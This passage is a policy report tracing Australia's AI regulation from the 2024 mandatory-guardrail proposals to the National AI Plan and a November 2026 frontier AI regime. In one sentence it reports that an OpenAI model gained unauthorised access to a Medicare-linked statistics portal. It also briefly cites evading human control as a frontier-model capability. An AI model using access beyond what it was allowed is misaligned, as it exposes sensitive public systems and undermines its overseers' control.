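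## What the government chose after the consultation

In December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing laws, without committing to add the ten guardrails to them. In November 2026 it announced binding duties and a new regulator, but only for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It did not adopt any of its three options as proposed.

### The Senate committee's case for an act

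In November 2024, weeks after the consultation closed, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended option 3, a whole-of-economy act for high-risk AI. It wanted the act to define high-risk uses by principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples, including general-purpose models such as large language models. The University of Sydney and the Productivity Commission had also wanted principles backed by examples, but the committee wanted the examples to have legal force.

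The committee also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work. Its members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, objected to treating all such uses as high-risk. They commented on all 13 recommendations but proposed no alternatives. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock added their own recommendations.

Some of the committee's evidence supported putting duties on developers. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, senators gave Google a list of 28 products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training AI. Google replied that it trained its models only on publicly available data, and pointed them to its privacy policy. The Council, of which Google is a founding member, had told the inquiry that transparency was a key principle of responsible AI adoption. Google's reply suggests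 that companies can endorse transparency and still disclose little, a problem the proposed duty to reveal data sources was meant to address.

The industry department told the same inquiry that the government had acknowledged existing laws were not enough to guard against AI's potential risks. A year later, the government based its policy on those laws.

The Australian Government (2026) did not respond to the committee until 1 April 2026. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which it accepted. On the recommendations for an act and a definition of high-risk AI, it called a "comprehensive regulatory approach" essential but said established laws would remain the foundation. This in effect rejected the act and left the definition with little purpose, because there were no guardrails to apply to high-risk AI.

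### The change of course in 2025

By the time of that response, Tim Ayres had replaced Ed Husic as minister for industry and science. Ayres took over after the May 2025 election, with Andrew Charlton as assistant minister for technology.

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission advised the government to consider AI-specific law only as a last resort, where agencies could not adapt existing rules and a technology-neutral law would not work. The commission recommended pausing the guardrails until agencies had finished looking for gaps in their own laws. This extended its 2024 advice to wait for real risks to emerge.

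The governing Labor Party was divided. Husic, now on the backbench, publicly called for an economy-wide AI act because he was concerned that fixing laws one at a time would leave gaps. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, wanted no more regulation than necessary to protect people. The commission was concerned that a broad act would burden harmless uses and duplicate rules that already worked.

### What the National AI Plan did with the guardrails

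The government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025. The mandatory guardrails do not appear in the plan, so it neither adopts nor expressly abandons them. Under the plan, agencies and regulators remain responsible for addressing AI harms in their own fields, and the government will introduce targeted laws where it finds a need.

The plan does not state that the government abandoned the guardrails, but two early commentaries, MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* and an analysis by Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), said that it confirmed their end. The three academics called this a "major reversal". The law firm Maddocks reported that the government had confirmed it would not proceed with the guardrails, so the commentaries were right about the outcome. Maddocks also reported that feedback on the proposals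 had informed the plan.

The plan was close to option 1 but weaker, because it left each agency to decide whether its laws needed anything new. A Treasury review had already found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as buyers of other goods, so the government planned only minor clarifications to consumer law.

Some changes to existing law will still create new duties. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. A retailer whose software rejects job applicants would probably have to disclose this. The guardrails would also have required the retailer or its supplier to test the software for bias, which the new duty does not.

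Goldenfein and colleagues thought avoiding major legal change fitted the plan's primary goal. The plan's first set of actions concerns infrastructure, local capability and investment. The plan cites announced data centre projects that could grow to more than A$100 billion, including A$20 billion from Amazon and A$5 billion from Microsoft. The government therefore had its own economic reasons for restraint, apart from anything industry groups told it.

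The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation. The statement appears in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on regulation.

IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported that the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the plan's promise to put workers first but urged the government to use existing laws to hold large technology companies accountable.

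### A safety institute without regulatory powers

Ayres and Charlton had announced a new technical body in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* in November 2025, a week before the plan. The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators. It would study "upstream" risks, which arise from how developers build and train models, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when the models are used. Regulators would tell the institute about any gaps they found in their laws.

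The government said that the institute would not be a regulator. The institute would therefore probably need developers' cooperation to examine a model before release. The 2024 proposals would have required testing before release.

The institute resembles the expert panel that the Council proposed in 2023, but Australia had other reasons to create such a body. In November 2023 Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and committed to developing ways to evaluate models and supporting research on the risks of frontier AI.

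Charlton later argued for studying frontier AI separately. He said consumer protection and regulation could deal with near-term problems, but governments also had to prepare for risks they could not yet fully prove, because if they waited for undeniable evidence they might act too late. In 2024, the department had made a similar argument for regulating general-purpose models.

### The return to legislation in 2026

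In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027. The announcement focused on the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian creative work.

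The government set up the Office of AI to coordinate policy. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that it would have no statutory powers, while Opposition Leader Angus Taylor said it would add bureaucracy and slow AI adoption, SBS reported. The government continued to work on consumer harms through other laws. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists privacy, workplace safety, consumer protection and a digital duty of care for online services among the government's safety priorities of 20 July.

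A security incident then made frontier AI a higher priority. In June, a model from the American company OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. After OpenAI reported the access, the government commissioned a rapid review in September. It published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

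Albanese announced the new regime the same day. All frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with what Albanese called significant penalties. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The reviewers had recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Accepting that recommendation does not commit the government to creating the offences.

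These duties are not yet law. *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI* (Sugue, 2026) reports that an executive at the security company Fortinet said more detail on the legislation was likely in 2027. That fits the timetable for the bill Albanese promised in July, although the government could still legislate for frontier AI separately.

### How the 2026 plan differs from the 2024 proposals

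| | 2024 proposals | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers the duties | A use that could cause serious harm, or the general-purpose nature of a model | Developing frontier AI, with no technical threshold reported so far |
| What is required | Ten guardrails, including testing, human oversight, a complaints process, records and conformity assessment | Independent evaluation, security controls, risk assessment, disclosure of safety frameworks and incident notification |
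| Who enforces them | Existing regulators under options 1 and 2, joined by an AI regulator under option 3 | A new regulator for frontier AI |

Like option 3, the 2026 plan would bind developers directly, but it would cover far fewer companies. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model or a retailer that buys a CV-screening tool would have no new duties, and neither would the supplier unless it also developed frontier AI. People treated unfairly through the use of these tools would still depend on existing credit, privacy and discrimination law.

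For the companies it covers, the new plan is stricter in two ways. In 2024 the department left open whether developers could assess their own systems, but Albanese promised independent evaluation. The earlier proposals would have had deployers report serious failures to developers. Under the new plan, developers would report incidents to the government, including cases where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. In an incident like the one involving the Medicare portal, officials could act without waiting for the company to volunteer the information.

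The definition of frontier AI is still unsettled. The Senate committee had described frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design chemical weapons or evading human control. The government could instead use a computing threshold like those it considered in 2024. The choice matters to technology companies that adapt a frontier model, because they might count as developers too if they modify it heavily.

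Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP in Australia and New Zealand, welcomed the November announcement but told Sugue that the government had to be clear about which AI it was regulating. She argued that the debate over frontier models had overshadowed the AI that businesses and agencies already use.

### What the Council said, and what it can take credit for

The December 2025 plan included only part of what the Council had asked for. The Council had wanted no overarching act or single regulator, and the plan included neither. But the plan also left out mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, which the Council had supported.

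Nothing in the plan shows that the Council caused this outcome. The plan cites the Council once, for an estimate that AI could help detect far more lung cancers at the earliest stage. In *Address at the National Tech Summit*, Ayres thanked Kassabgi and Scott Farquhar, by then the Council's chair, for hosting the event. That is evidence that the Council had access to the minister, but other opponents of an AI act also had the government's attention, including several of the government's own regulators and the Productivity Commission.

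The Council also failed to win a copyright exception that would make it easier to train AI models in Australia. Farquhar called for one in a speech to the National Press Club in July 2025, but the government ruled it out in October and repeated the decision in the plan. In July 2026, the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* went further, promising that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

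In February 2026, the Council called for more consultation between government and industry on the impact of AI. Smith (2026) reported in *The Australian Financial Review* that the Council's policy director, Lucinda Longcroft, wanted regulatory clarity to encourage investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure. Only 7 per cent of technology leaders thought Australia was ready to meet future demand for AI. The call for clarity did not commit the Council to a particular kind of law, since either a well-drafted act or guidance on existing law could provide it.

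The Council has made no known public statement on the regulator announced in November 2026. Sugue's round-up of industry reactions quoted SAP, Fortinet and the technology services company Logicalis, but not the Council. The Council objected to a single AI regulator in 2024, but it may view a body that would supervise only frontier developers differently. Its member Google, which develops frontier models, would face the new duties directly, while most smaller members would not.
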